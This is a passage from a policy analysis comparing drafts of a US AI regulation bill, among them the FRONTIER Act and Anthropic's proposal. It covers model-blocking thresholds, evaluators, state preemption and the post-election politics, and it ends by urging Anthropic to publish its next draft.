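| Grounds for blocking a model | Imminent danger above the thresholds for deaths, injuries or damage | Unacceptable risk to society, or safeguards too weak for the model's abilities |
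| Who tests models | Registered evaluators, with no licence required | Government agencies or outsiders the government has authorised |
| Waiting period before a much more capable model helps build its successor | None reported | About 60 to 90 days |
| State laws | Federal law replaces several kinds | States may set stricter rules in many areas |

The critics were not necessarily responsible for all of this, because the politics had changed in the meantime. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors announced that stronger state laws would survive her bill too. The critics' influence is clearest in Cimino's promise to revise the draft, which he made before the election, but that promise was narrow. By Wiblin's account, it did not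 give states the power to halt a model. Amodei made the larger concession after the election, when Anthropic had much less chance of getting the original terms.

Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei still opposes a ban or a general pause. But a campaign for a ban may help him by making his proposals look moderate to legislators who would otherwise have found them extreme.

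Amodei's essay is also only an outline, and a company can more easily endorse a broad principle than a clause that a court could enforce against it. Anthropic should publish its next draft bill on the day it sends the bill to Congress. The company would lose some freedom to bargain in private, but critics could point out the bill's faults while legislators were still deciding what they wanted, without waiting for a leak.
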